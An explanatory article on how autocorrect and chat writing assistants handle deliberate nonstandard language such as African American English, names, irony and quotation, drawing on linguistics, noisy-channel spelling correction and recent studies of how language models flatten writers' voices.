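# When writing assistants should preserve a user's deliberate nonstandard language

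## What is deliberate nonstandard language, and what can an assistant do with it?

Writing assistants are programs that change a person's text or suggest changes to it. They include phone autocorrect, grammar checkers such as Grammarly, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people often ask to proofread their writing. They usually correct text to match the standard variety, the form of a language that schools, publishers and official bodies treat as correct. A departure is any word, spelling, punctuation or construction that differs from the standard variety, whether or not the writer meant it. Some departures are slips that the writer would be glad to fix. Others are there because the writer talks that way, is copying someone else's words, or is making a joke. An assistant that cannot tell these apart will either leave mistakes in the text or remove things the writer wanted.

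### Standard English and other dialects

Standard English is itself a dialect. In *Standard English*, the sociolinguist Trudgill explains that a variety becomes standard when a society settles on it for particular purposes, dictionaries and grammar books give it a fixed public form, and it then stabilises. Nobody explicitly chose the standard variety of English. It was the one already spoken by the people with the most power, wealth and prestige, and Trudgill estimates that only about 12 to 15 per cent of Britain's population are native speakers of it. It still has real authority. Pullum and Huddleston, in *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, point out that publishers, broadcasters and governments broadly agree on which English to use in public, and that writers mostly accept editing that brings their work into line with it.

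Both standard and nonstandard English can be formal or informal. Trudgill gives "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" as an example of very informal Standard English. "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is rather formal, but the verb "were" places it in a dialect of northern England. Slang and swearing alone therefore do not make a sentence nonstandard.

Pullum and Huddleston also use different symbols to mark "house the" and "Kim and me saw the accident". The first puts the article after the noun, which English speakers do not do. The second is ungrammatical in Standard English, but it follows the rules of dialects whose speakers always use "me" when they join the pronoun to another noun. A checker with a single category for incorrect text cannot record this difference.

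### Three rules of African American English

Much of the research on dialect and language technology concerns African American English (AAE), which some sources call African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a grammatically patterned variety that many but not all African Americans use, as do some other people. Researchers usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), a term Deas and colleagues avoid because it suggests that AAE falls short of a norm. The word "departure" refers to a difference from the standard and does not imply a fault.

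In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, resolved to take account of African American English, which it called Ebonics, when teaching its pupils Standard English. Newspapers ridiculed the idea as an endorsement of slang or bad grammar. The Linguistic Society of America replied in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) that the variety is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". A dialect with rules has sentences its speakers reject as well as sentences they accept, and linguists have documented both.

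In African American English (AAE), the uninflected "be", which linguists call habitual "be", marks something that happens regularly. Rickford (1997), in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, contrasts "He runnin", meaning that he is running, with "He be runnin", meaning that he is usually running. Standard English needs an adverb such as "usually" to express that difference. Lisa Green's *Survey chapter* on AAE includes a sentence that the grammar rules out, "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands". A pool stays in one place, so its being there cannot recur. The grammar does allow "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which generalises over many pools.

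Writers can also get "be" wrong. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, Pullum discusses a newspaper column in which William Raspberry, an African American journalist, mocked the Oakland decision with an invented cab driver. The driver says "What you be talkin' 'bout" to mean "what are you talking about right now", which is a grammatical error in AAE. Pullum explains that the normal AAE for that meaning is "What you talkin' 'bout", without "be".

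The missing verb in that corrected sentence follows its own rule. Linguists call "am", "is" and "are" forms of the copula, and AAE speakers can omit it, as in "he good", under conditions that Pullum (1997) lists in *Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language*. The verb must be in the present tense, unstressed and affirmative. It cannot be "am" or habitual "be", and it cannot open a clause or end a phrase. Speakers therefore do not reduce "I'm your puppet" to "I your puppet". In "I don't think you ready, are you?" they can drop the "are" before "ready" but have to keep the one in the tag. Pullum points out that Russian, Arabic and Hungarian have similar rules. Standard English comes close when it shortens the same verb to one consonant in "he's tall".

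In negative concord, which critics call the double negative, AAE uses negative words that agree with the negative verb where SAE uses "ever" and "any". Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, pair the AAE sentence "I don't never have no problems" with the SAE "I don't ever have any problems". Italian also requires negative concord. "Non ha telefonato nessuno", literally "not has telephoned no one", is the correct way to say that nobody called. Pullum answers the old objection that two negatives make a positive by pointing out that, by the same reasoning, "I ain't never seen nothin' like it", with three negatives, should offend nobody. More seriously, he argues that languages differ in how they mark negation, and that formal logic does not settle which way is right.

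AAE speakers can also put the negative verb first, so "Ain't nobody gonna find out" can be a statement, not a question. They do not do this when the subject is a plain name, so "Ain't Mary gonna find out" does not work as a statement.

None of these features is required in every sentence. Green records both "Sue runnin" and "Sue is runnin", and Pullum notes that one person may say "Nobody likes him" and "Don't nobody like him" interchangeably. Such mixing is ordinary in AAE, so inconsistency is weak evidence of a mistake, though a proofreader might take it for carelessness.

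### Other reasons to depart from the standard

Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, finds little reason to think that people on social media are unable to write more standard language. Some write in a spoken dialect, as with "finna" for "fixing to". Some mix languages, such as Hindi and English, which signals who they are. The extra letters in "coooolllllll" convey feeling, and "lol" can mark a remark as not quite serious.

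Writers often create irony by imitating someone else's voice. Eisenstein's example is a tweet by the comedian Sarah Silverman, "ya ur website suxx bro", which he reads as criticism in the voice of a caricature, the sort of person who ends sentences with "bro". If an editor changed "bro" to "brother", readers might wonder whether Silverman was addressing an actual brother.

In a quotation, the nonstandard language is someone else's. A journalist transcribing an interview or a historian copying a soldier's letter has a duty to reproduce the original, and tidying it makes the record less accurate. Names and invented words pose a simpler problem because they may be missing from reference books. "Flickr", for example, is the correct spelling of the website's name. The scholar Robert Williams invented the word "Ebonics" in 1975 by combining "ebony" and "phonics".

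Literary writers use all of these and add choices of their own. Mark Twain has Huckleberry Finn narrate a whole novel in dialect, and E. E. Cummings wrote poems with few capitals. Older forms can also be deliberate. Pullum and Huddleston observe that actors in period plays and Quakers who still say "thou" are not making a mistake, although "thou" is not part of present-day Standard English. These categories overlap. For example, a novelist who writes dialogue in AAE is using dialect, reported speech and literary style at once.

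Researchers call changing text toward the standard variety "normalization." Eisenstein objects that it assumes everyone agrees on the standard form, when "flvr" could become either "flavor" or "flavour." He also argues that text often cannot be normalized without changing its meaning, because the nonstandard form carries part of the message.

### Habit, choice and error

A departure from standard English is deliberate if the writer would keep it when asked about it, and an error if the writer would want it fixed. Deliberate departures include dialect the writer never consciously planned, since most speech involves no decision about grammar. Rickford illustrates this with the standard plural. English speakers add an "s" sound to "cat" and a "z" sound to "dog" without consciously learning the rule, and a person who grew up with habitual "be" uses it in the same way. If only planned departures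 counted as deliberate, an assistant would have to respect a novelist's imitation of AAE but could correct a native speaker's own AAE.

Habit alone doesn't show that a writer wants to keep a form. Someone who has written "definately" for twenty years will probably still want it corrected. The answer can also change with the document. A writer may want "He be working late" in a memoir but "He usually works late" in a job application, where the AAE form counts as an error in this sense, although it is good AAE. One weakness of the test is that the answer depends partly on how the question sounds. Pullum writes that many African Americans have learned to feel ashamed of AAE, and a question that treats a dialect form as a probable mistake may push the writer to give it up.

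A short passage shows how hard the distinction is to draw from the words alone. Suppose that someone sends it to a chat assistant with the request "proofread this":

> Mama said, "He be working late, so don't nobody wait up." The sign on the shop read NO REFUNS. Very profeshunal. We was broke by then, and I new the money was gone.

It contains six departures.

| Words | What they are | Nearest standard form |
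|---|---|---|
| He be working late | Dialect in speech (habitual "be") | He usually works late |
| don't nobody wait up | Dialect in speech (negative concord) | Don't anybody wait up, or nobody waits up |
| REFUNS | Quoted misspelling | REFUNDS |
| profeshunal | Ironic misspelling | professional |
| We was | Ambiguous: the narrator's dialect or a slip | We were |
| new | Error | knew |

"Very profeshunal" also lacks a verb, but short fragments like that are informal Standard English, so it does not add a seventh.

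Anyone can establish that these six forms are nonstandard in context. Trudgill remarks that codification has made most features of English clearly standard or clearly not. But dictionaries and grammar books don't record what this writer meant, and the spelling can mislead. A tool that only looked words up would flag "profeshunal" and "REFUNS", though the writer wants both, and in "REFUNS" the narrator is accurately quoting a sign painter's error. The same tool would miss the one clear mistake, "new", because it is a real word.

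Grammar is no more reliable as evidence. "She at work", an example from Deas and colleagues, is a complete sentence in AAE, but it is also what a writer of SAE produces by skipping a word. "He be working late" could in principle be "He'll be working late" with two letters missing. The context counts against that reading, because the words are Mama's and negative concord follows immediately.

The context gives less help with "We was." It would fit a narrator who shares Mama's dialect. Green's AAE examples include "What they was doing?", and "was" with a plural subject also occurs in other dialects. Nothing else in the narration is clearly dialect, but that proves little because people switch between varieties from one sentence to the next. The writer knows whether "We was" is deliberate, but the passage doesn't show it.

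### Four possible actions

When an assistant finds nonstandard language in a user's text, it can leave it alone, ask the writer about it, correct it and show the change, or correct it without mentioning the change. Choosing among these actions requires a rule, which depends on evidence about what assistants do and what writers want.

Leaving a departure means returning the words unchanged and without comment. This suits Mama's speech, but if the assistant leaves "new", the writer doesn't get the proofreading they asked for.

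With a query, the assistant points out the departure from standard usage and lets the writer decide. For the narration, it might ask whether "We was" is the narrator's voice or should read "We were". A question about one doubtful verb takes little of the writer's attention, but most people would stop reading the questions if they got six about four sentences.

In a visible correction, the assistant changes the text and shows that it has done so, for instance with a tracked change or a note under the text. Unlike a query, a correction replaces the writer's words even if the writer does nothing.

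A silent correction is a change that the assistant makes without showing it. The writer can find it only by comparing the two versions, which few people will do with a long document. When "new" becomes "knew" this hardly matters. But language models tend to default to SAE, as Dunlap and McCoy note, and an assistant with that tendency might return the whole passage like this:

> Mama said, "He is working late, so nobody should wait up." The sign on the shop read NO REFUNDS. Very professional. We were broke by then, and I knew the money was gone.

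Every sentence is now correct SAE. Mama was describing what he usually does, and now she is talking about tonight. The sign no longer has a mistake, so "Very professional" no longer works as a joke and could be read as praise of the shop's refund policy.

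## How does autocorrect decide what a writer meant?

Autocorrect uses the letters typed, usually some of the words before them, and statistics about which words people use and which typing errors they make to estimate the word the writer most probably intended. The estimate is right often enough to make touchscreen typing tolerable, but the method favours common words, so its wrong corrections tend to affect rare ones such as names, slang and dialect words.

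### The noisy-channel method

The usual approach uses an idea from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The writer's intended word passes through a "noisy channel", here the writer's spelling and typing, and comes out as the letters on the screen. The program works backwards from those letters to the intended word. Kernighan, Church and Gale applied this idea to spelling at AT&T Bell Laboratories in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (1990), and a group at IBM did so at about the same time.

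For each word w that the writer might have meant, the program multiplies two probabilities:

P(w) × P(typed | w)

The program scores each candidate word w by multiplying two probabilities. The first, called the prior, is the probability that a writer would use w at all. In the simplest version, it is the word's share of a large collection of text. The second is the probability that someone who meant w would have typed exactly these letters. The program picks the word with the highest product. By Bayes' rule, that is also the most probable word given what the writer typed, provided the two estimates are good.

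Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the misspelling "acress" in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*. It isn't in the dictionary, so the program lists the dictionary words one slip away, where a slip is a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter or two neighbouring letters swapped. The list is "actress", "cress", "caress", "access", "across" and "acres". Counts from collections of real misspellings give the probability of each slip. Leaving out the "t" of "actress" is a fairly common kind of slip, but "across" is about 13 times as common a word, and it scores slightly higher, 2.8 to 2.7 on the scale they use.

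That answer is wrong, because the writer was describing an actress in the phrase "versatile acress whose". When the program also uses the neighbouring words to estimate the prior, "actress" becomes about 200 times as likely as "across" in that position, so the program chooses "actress".

The formula treats any difference between the intended word and the typed letters as noise. A program that allows for spelling by sound could correctly trace "profeshunal", in the passage about Mama and the shop sign, to "professional". But the formula has no term for deliberate misspellings, so the program would correct the spelling and remove the joke.

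### Why "finna" can become "Fiona"

The prior causes a different problem for dialect words. Suppose someone types "finna", meaning "fixing to", and the keyboard considers only two words, "finna" and the name "Fiona". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Keyboard | Candidate | P(w) | P(typed \| w) | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | finna | 0.00000001 | 0.95 | 0.0000000095 | 0.32 |
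| New | Fiona | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 0.00000002 | 0.68 |
| Personalised | finna | 0.000001 | 0.95 | 0.00000095 | 0.98 |
| Personalised | Fiona | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 0.00000002 | 0.02 |

When a writer types "finna" on the new keyboard, those letters are 95 times as likely if the writer meant "finna" as if they meant "Fiona". But "Fiona" is 200 times as common in the text that set the keyboard's priors, so the keyboard gives "Fiona" a probability of about 0.68 and chooses it.

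The personalised keyboard has learned that this writer uses "finna" a hundred times as often as the average writer. "Fiona" is still the more common word, but the keyboard now gives "finna" a probability of about 0.98 of being the intended word. Much less learning would have been enough, since "finna" becomes the more probable choice in this example once its prior slightly more than doubles.

The new keyboard at least had "finna" in its dictionary. The basic method treats any word outside the dictionary as an error and leaves it out of the list of words the writer might have meant. Jurafsky and Martin cite a test in which a 100,000-word dictionary contained only 73% of the different words in a set of web searches, and lacked "pics", "google" and "mallorca". Newer systems build far larger dictionaries from web pages, which adds more slang but also many misspellings.

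### When the typed word is a real word

A program that checks only unknown words would miss the error in "I new the money was gone", because "new" is a valid word. According to a research survey cited by Jurafsky and Martin, between 25% and 40% of spelling errors are valid words. To catch them, a program has to treat every word as a possible mistake and include the word as typed among the candidates for what the writer meant.

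One example is "two of thew". "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, but it could also be "the" with an extra letter typed by mistake. If people type 95% of words correctly, "the" scores 333 as the intended word and "thew" scores 9.45, so the program changes it to "the". If a careful writer makes every kind of slip fifty times less often, the score for "the" drops to about 6.7, and the program leaves "thew" alone. The right treatment of the same text can therefore depend on how often the writer makes mistakes.

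Jurafsky and Martin note that the basic method, when applied to every word in a text, replaces correct but rare words, such as names, with more frequent ones. More careful systems change a word only if the correction is more probable by a set margin. With a margin of ten to one, the new keyboard would leave "finna" alone, because "Fiona" is only about twice as probable, but it would still fix "thew", whose correction is about 35 times as probable. A wider margin also lets more real typos through, so the right setting depends on how much worse a wrong correction is than a missed one.

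Some spell-checkers make a further decision, which is whether to replace the word automatically or only query it, by flagging it and offering suggestions.

### Pressing harder to keep a word

Much of the noise on a touchscreen comes from fingertips, which cover several keys and often land to one side of their target. The keyboard therefore turns each tap into a set of probabilities over nearby letters and combines these with a prior from a language model.

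In 2014, Weir, Pohl and colleagues built two keyboards on this principle, described in *Uncertain Text Entry on Mobile Devices*. They trained the language model on tweets but kept only sentences in which every word appeared in a list of 330,000 words, so a single unlisted name or slang word excluded the whole sentence.

Weir and colleagues also described what they called the autocorrect trap. Writers can undo a correction or switch the feature off, but autocorrect still frustrates people who use regional dialect, mix languages or type words missing from its dictionary. To test whether people could predict such corrections, they showed 28 people 20 phrases, some in plain English and others with slang, proper nouns or foreign expressions, and asked whether a phone would change each one. They then typed the phrases into three phones to check. For phrases that the phones did change, people most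 often answered that correction was certain. They were worse at recognising phrases that the phones would leave alone, and often expected the phones to correct them.

Their second keyboard, ForceType, let writers act on such a hunch by pressing harder. The keyboard spreads the probability of each tap around the point of contact in a bell curve, whose width is

σ = C / pressure

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation and C is a constant. At average pressure, σ was half the width of a key. Pressing twice as hard halves it to a quarter, so nearly all the probability falls on the key under the finger and the language model has little room to substitute another letter. In the "finna" example, firm presses might cut P(typed | Fiona) from 0.01 to 0.001. "Finna" would then win with a probability of about 0.83, even on the new keyboard.

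Sixteen people tested the idea, about eight on each version of the keyboard, and the researchers excluded one whose taps rarely hit the right key. Each person copied 40 text messages, half of which contained at least one word missing from Android's English dictionary. People using ForceType fixed 10.86% of words by hand, compared with 19.48% for those using ordinary autocorrect. They also typed faster, at 19.23 words a minute compared with 15.42.

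It is less clear that deliberate pressing caused the improvement. Weir and colleagues report a fixed spread of one full key width for the ordinary keyboard, twice the spread they give for ForceType at average pressure. If both figures are right, ForceType corrected less aggressively even when nobody pressed hard. The typing speeds raise the same doubt. If people gained mainly by protecting unknown words, ForceType should have helped most on the messages that contained them, but both groups slowed down on those messages by similar amounts. ForceType saved people work, but the final texts were about equally accurate in both groups, with roughly 3% of characters wrong.

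Pressing harder also helps only writers who foresee the unwanted correction. The survey suggests that people often can when asked about a list of phrases, but someone typing quickly may not stop to consider whether the phone's dictionary includes "finna". Still, writers often need a way to keep such words. Weir and colleagues filtered a public collection of messages by length and characters, and 78% of the 5,733 that remained contained a word missing from Android's dictionary.

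### What keyboards learn from their users

Current keyboards mostly rely on learning the writer's vocabulary. Tang's *Autocorrect and Beyond* describes two kinds of memory. A short-term cache raises the probability of words the writer has typed recently, so a rare name may be left uncorrected after a few uses. A personal dictionary stores words the writer has explicitly accepted. Jurafsky and Martin add that systems can put a word in the dictionary when the writer rejects a correction, and that phones can take names from the address book or calendar.

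A rejected correction is good evidence that the writer meant the nonstandard form, because they saw the standard form next to their own and kept theirs. Repetition is weaker evidence, since habitual misspellings such as "definately" recur too. An accepted correction may not show what the writer meant if they never noticed it.

Fortune (2023) reported that Apple's autocorrect would switch in iOS 17 to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants, and would stop turning an expletive into "ducking". Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, promised that "the keyboard will learn it too". The expletive is common in text messages, so the old correction probably had more to do with which words Apple chose to offer than with any estimate of what people meant.

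The transformer runs on the phone. According to TWiT, a podcast network, it considers the whole sentence and works alongside a built-in dictionary and the user's typing history. MacRumors' *How to Use and Disable Autocorrect on iPhone* describes the result as less aggressive with slang, acronyms and colloquialisms. TapSmart, a site for iPhone users, finds that it generally leaves intentional word choices alone more often. These are impressions from people who write about Apple products, and they don't report how often the keyboard still changes a dialect word.

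iPhones also underline each word they have corrected, and a tap on the underlined word brings back what the writer typed. That makes the correction visible, at least to someone who looks at the text before pressing send.

Google's Gboard keyboard can share some of what it learns across phones through federated learning. Each phone trains a copy of the language model on its owner's typing and sends only the changes, encrypted, to a central server. The server averages the changes from many phones into the next release. This can make a word that is common in one community more probable for everybody, without Google ever collecting the messages. Tang acknowledges that autocorrect may still get a writer's first uses of a word wrong, and that it is hard to train one model on phones whose owners write so differently. AAE speakers have told researchers that they still struggle with such tools.

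Remembering a writer's spellings does little to help a keyboard handle ironic misspellings, because the irony is meant for a single sentence. If the writer restores "profeshunal" once and the keyboard stores it, the keyboard may not correct the same misspelling when the writer later makes it by accident.

### Names

Personalisation is also limited with names, because a person can teach her own phone her name but other people's phones may still change it. Mooren Bofill, a designer, told Campaign Canada that when the BlackBerry first came out, she got many emails that began "Hi Moron". She started going by "Mo", partly for that reason.

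"I Am Not a Typo" is a British campaign that wants technology companies to add more names to their dictionaries. One of its supporters, the journalist Dhruti Shah, has seen autocorrect turn her first name into "Dorito". Shah reports in *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?* that the campaign checked baby names from England and Wales in 2021 against Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary, which rejected 41% of them. In the campaign's similar test for Northern Ireland, the dictionary rejected 1,430 of 3,367 names, or 42%, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect filters*.

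The campaign repeated the English and Welsh test with names from 2023. Of the 12,072 names, 5,157 (43%) counted as typos, including Ottilie, Fiadh, Zayaan and Macsen (MadTechMag, 2025). Dua, Keir and Rishi had become acceptable by then, which led the campaign to ask whether technology companies favour "the famous over the numerous".

These percentages count each name once, however many babies received it. The most popular rejected name, Ottilie, went to only 662 girls, so the share of children with a rejected name must be well below 43%. The Northern Irish figure has another weakness, because the official lists leave out accents. The campaign tested "Oisin", so we don't know whether the dictionary would have accepted "Oisín". A dictionary test shows which names a checker would flag, but a phone keyboard may also replace them.

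The campaign also released a survey by the polling company Censuswide, in which 41% of UK adults, and 62% of 16- to 24-year-olds, said that autocorrect had changed their name or that software had flagged it as incorrect. Of the people affected, 61% felt negatively about it, and one in ten called the technology racist. The question didn't separate having a name replaced from having it underlined in red, which is much less serious, so the survey doesn't show how common replacement is.

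Rashmi Dyal-Chand, a law professor at Northeastern University, bases a legal argument on such cases. Her 2021 article "Autocorrecting for Whiteness", in the *Boston University Law Review*, catalogued corrections of non-Anglo names to Anglo ones ("Aziza" to "Alicia"), to words that hint at ethnicity ("Rashmi" to "sashimi") and to words that aren't names at all ("DaShawn" to "dash away"). In *Sharing whiteness*, Dyal-Chand (2024) summarises her argument that autocorrect is part of the basic infrastructure people need for civic and cultural life, and that it is more useful to people who are Anglo or white.

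Dyal-Chand's later article connects autocorrect's treatment of names with property law. She treats property as including rights to use and benefit from things, as well as ownership. She builds on the legal scholar Cheryl Harris, who argued in 1993 that American law has protected the advantages of being white as a kind of property. In her view, if autocorrect serves Anglo names better, people with those names have a superior right of use. The companies own the algorithms and can keep them as trade secrets, which prevents even regulators from inspecting them. Dyal-Chand wants reforms to property law, alongside civil rights law, that would require fair access.

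The noisy-channel formula contains nothing about race, but because it penalises rarity, it will burden some groups more if their names are scarce in the dictionary and the training text. "Ottilie" and "Teddie" fail the dictionary test too, and Dyal-Chand doesn't claim that companies set out to serve white people. Her examples establish that such corrections happen, but neither the examples nor the campaign's overall percentages measure how much more often they happen to one group than another. The property theory is a proposal for changing the law, and someone could accept that the corrections are unfair without accepting that they create property.

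### What most typists gain

Dyal-Chand grants that autocorrect makes typing more convenient, especially with thumbs on a small screen. The gain is large. Weir and colleagues had ten people type phrases from work emails without being able to correct them. Compared with the keys people actually hit, their first keyboard, GPType, cut the share of wrong characters by 4.9 percentage points when people were sitting, 5 when standing and 7.6 when walking. A five-point drop means about one fewer wrong character in every four words. SwiftKey, a commercial keyboard they also tested, made a significant improvement too.

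Typing without autocorrect is laborious. *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour* (Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues, 2018) logged the messages of 12 people for 28 days on a keyboard that offered suggestions but corrected nothing. Backspaces made up 20.3% of all keystrokes, yet an average session of 34 keystrokes still left about two misspelt words. That count is probably too high, because the software treated any word missing from its dictionary as a mistake, which could include a friend's name. The study also had no comparison group using autocorrect, and it cites earlier research in which people who used autocorrect backspaced more than people who didn't.

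The campaign's complaint is about who misses out on autocorrect's benefits, so an average gain doesn't resolve it. But the campaign is asking only for more names in the dictionary, not for anyone to give up autocorrect. Researchers used to worry that large dictionaries would hide mistakes, because a misspelling of a common word can match a rare one. "Rian", one of the rejected boys' names, is also what people type when they swap two letters of "rain". But Jurafsky and Martin report that larger dictionaries proved more helpful in practice. A keyboard that uses context can accept "Rian" as a name and still correct "heavy rian", because "rain" is much more probable after "heavy".

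## How much do chat assistants change when asked to edit?

Autocorrect replaces one word at a time, but a chat assistant that edits a story usually writes the whole story out again, so it can change any word, including words that nobody would call mistakes. When people ask for an "improved" or "rewritten" version, assistants change the style a great deal, and different assistants change it in the same direction. An instruction to keep the writer's voice reduces the change by about a third. Researchers have tested requests for grammar corrections less often, and the results depend heavily on what else they gave the model.

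Voice means the recurring features of wording, grammar and punctuation that make a writer's text recognisable. It includes deliberate departures from the standard variety, but much of it is ordinary Standard English, such as a habit of writing "can't" instead of "cannot". An assistant could therefore make a writer's text less recognisable even if it kept every deliberate departure.

### What happens to a personal story

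In March 2026, van Nuenen (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, for the paper *Voice Under Revision*. The stories came from a collection of oral histories, written recollections and social media posts. Each model received each story with three different requests. The first was "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." The second asked the model to improve the story while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone". The third was only "Please rewrite the following story." This produced 2,700 rewrites.

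Van Nuenen compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 markers, which are features of style that a program can count. The table gives results for nine of them under the plain request to improve, averaged over the three models.

| Marker | Average change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on very common words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
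| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

Cohen's d expresses the size of a change in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Word length rose by only 8.5%, but average word length differs so little between stories that this counts as a very large change. Contractions fell by almost a third, but the change varied so much between stories that d is only about medium. Dashes appeared in 26% of the original stories and 72% of the rewrites.

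Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models' edits. Van Nuenen measured the amount of change by averaging the d values, ignoring their signs (mean |d|). This was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini, or 1.11 overall. With a request to "rewrite", it was 1.16 and every marker moved in the same direction as before, so the models polish text even without the word "improve".

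One of the stories, about a breakup, ends with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4, asked to improve the story, changed this to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." Elsewhere it corrected "everyday" to "every day", which the writer would probably welcome, and split a long run-on sentence into several tidy ones. Van Nuenen thinks the run-on conveyed how overwhelmed the writer felt. The writer may also have typed it in a hurry, but the edit removes it in either case.

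The amount of change also depended on how formal the story was originally. Contractions fell most in the transcripts of speech (d = −1.15), less in Reddit posts (−0.53) and hardly at all in the written recollections (−0.11), which were the most formal. GPT-5.4 even added a few contractions to the recollections. The models seem to have moved each story towards a moderate level of formality, so people who write the way they talk lose the most.

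Van Nuenen also looked at how the narrators told their stories. The rewrites had fewer clauses about doing or seeing things and fewer words like "because", but more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", and more abstract nouns, such as "realization". These changes were small to medium, but they shift the narrator's perspective from being in the middle of events to reflecting on them afterwards.

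### What "keep the author's voice" protects

Adding the instruction about voice and emotional tone cut mean |d| by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to the conventional threshold for a large change. The mean fell from 0.60 to 0.37 for GPT-5.4, from 1.29 to 0.93 for Claude and from 1.45 to 0.97 for Gemini, so GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without the instruction than the other two did with it.

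The instruction preserved some features much better than others. On average, contractions no longer became less common, and in rewrites by GPT-5.4 and Claude they were slightly more common than in the originals. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by roughly 55%. But the effects on first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15%, and vocabulary still became 35% more varied.

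Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it takes away. That fits the emotion words, which the models had been adding, and the pronouns, which they had been removing, but it doesn't fit contractions. The study's introduction says the instruction fails to protect them, but its measurements show that it does. Perhaps contractions are an obvious sign of an informal voice, whereas few people would notice how often a story uses "of".

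The average also hides cases where asking a model to preserve the author's voice backfired. Van Nuenen measured how much the stories differed from one another on 58 features of style. When asked only to improve the stories, Claude narrowed the differences on 78% of the features. When told to preserve the author's voice, it narrowed them on 95%. GPT-5.4 showed no such increase, and Gemini's was slight. In one story, the writer sees that a stranger online has taken the name "disgusting trash" and plainly describes becoming worried. In Claude's voice-preserving version, the writer says "Something inside me shifted", and later "Maybe especially strangers." Claude seems to have interpreted "voice" as a request for more expressive writing.

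The request for voice still began with "Please improve", so it gave the models two aims that can conflict. Van Nuenen didn't test a narrower request, such as correcting the spelling and leaving everything else unchanged. The 32% came from one short, general instruction, and a more specific one might do better.

### Matching rewrites to their originals

Researchers who study disputed authorship often rely on small habits of style that have little to do with a text's subject. Van Nuenen tested whether such habits survived when a chat assistant was simply asked to improve a story. A program measured each text's word length and letter patterns, then looked for the original story most like each rewrite.

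The program matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to the right story out of 300, compared with 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Random guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. A version of the test based on words instead of letter patterns gave similar results.

A human reader would do far better than the program, which ignored content, because the breakup story is still obviously about that breakup. Van Nuenen's separate scores for similarity of meaning stayed high, at 0.84 to 0.90, since such scores can miss changes of style. The test also has a weakness. If a model shifts every story a long way in the same direction, each rewrite can land closer to another story's original than to its own, even when the stories remain as different from one another as before.

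The stories did become more alike, though. Of the 58 features measured, differences between stories narrowed on 60% for GPT-5.4, 74% for Gemini and 78% for Claude. Van Nuenen also used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how predictable each text was. All three models had made the stories more predictable, even though the vocabulary within a story became more varied. There was no human comparison, so nobody knows how many of these stories the program could have matched after a professional editor had improved them.

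### Do different writers start to sound alike?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Their three studies cover more than 880,000 texts.

One study first scored the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, using five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. The scores varied less from text to text after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests ChatGPT may have contributed. But variation among the abstracts was already shrinking before the release, and for local news, the estimated share of AI-written articles didn't predict the decline.

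In a more direct test, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Their main results cover 12 combinations of three models, two requests and two types of text. The variance in complexity fell significantly in 10 of them, by roughly a fifth to a half. It rose in one, the abstracts that Llama 3 revised for grammar, but not significantly. The grammar request asked for "the best syntax and grammar, and other revisions that are necessary", so even this request allowed changes beyond grammar.

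In the second study, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' traits, such as age, gender, politics and personality, from their texts. They used speeches from the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and other writing by people whose traits they knew. After a model revised the texts, the classifiers' accuracy scores fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average. For age, the score fell from 35 to 26, close to the 24 expected from random guessing. The errors were also skewed towards classifying writers as older, male or Democratic. However, the classifiers were trained only on unrevised texts, so a change of style could confuse them even if the revised texts still held clues that a newly trained classifier would find.

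The third study looked for known links between particular words and traits. Women in Congress used more negative-emotion words than men, and revision reduced that difference from a d of 0.25 to 0.09. Some links remained, including those between swearing and certain personality traits. But Sourati and colleagues also count a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant, even if its size barely changes. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell only from 0.064 to 0.055.

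For *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) collected 106 argumentative essays written in English as a second language by students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-2.5-Max polish each one. The students had used words such as "we", "you" and "our" 17.16 times per 1,000 words, often to draw the reader in. In the polished versions, the rate fell to between 1.92 (GPT-4o) and 4.55 (Gemini). One student opened with a question to the reader and then wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant." GPT-4o turned the question into a statement and replaced the hatred with a "universally acknowledged" hazard.

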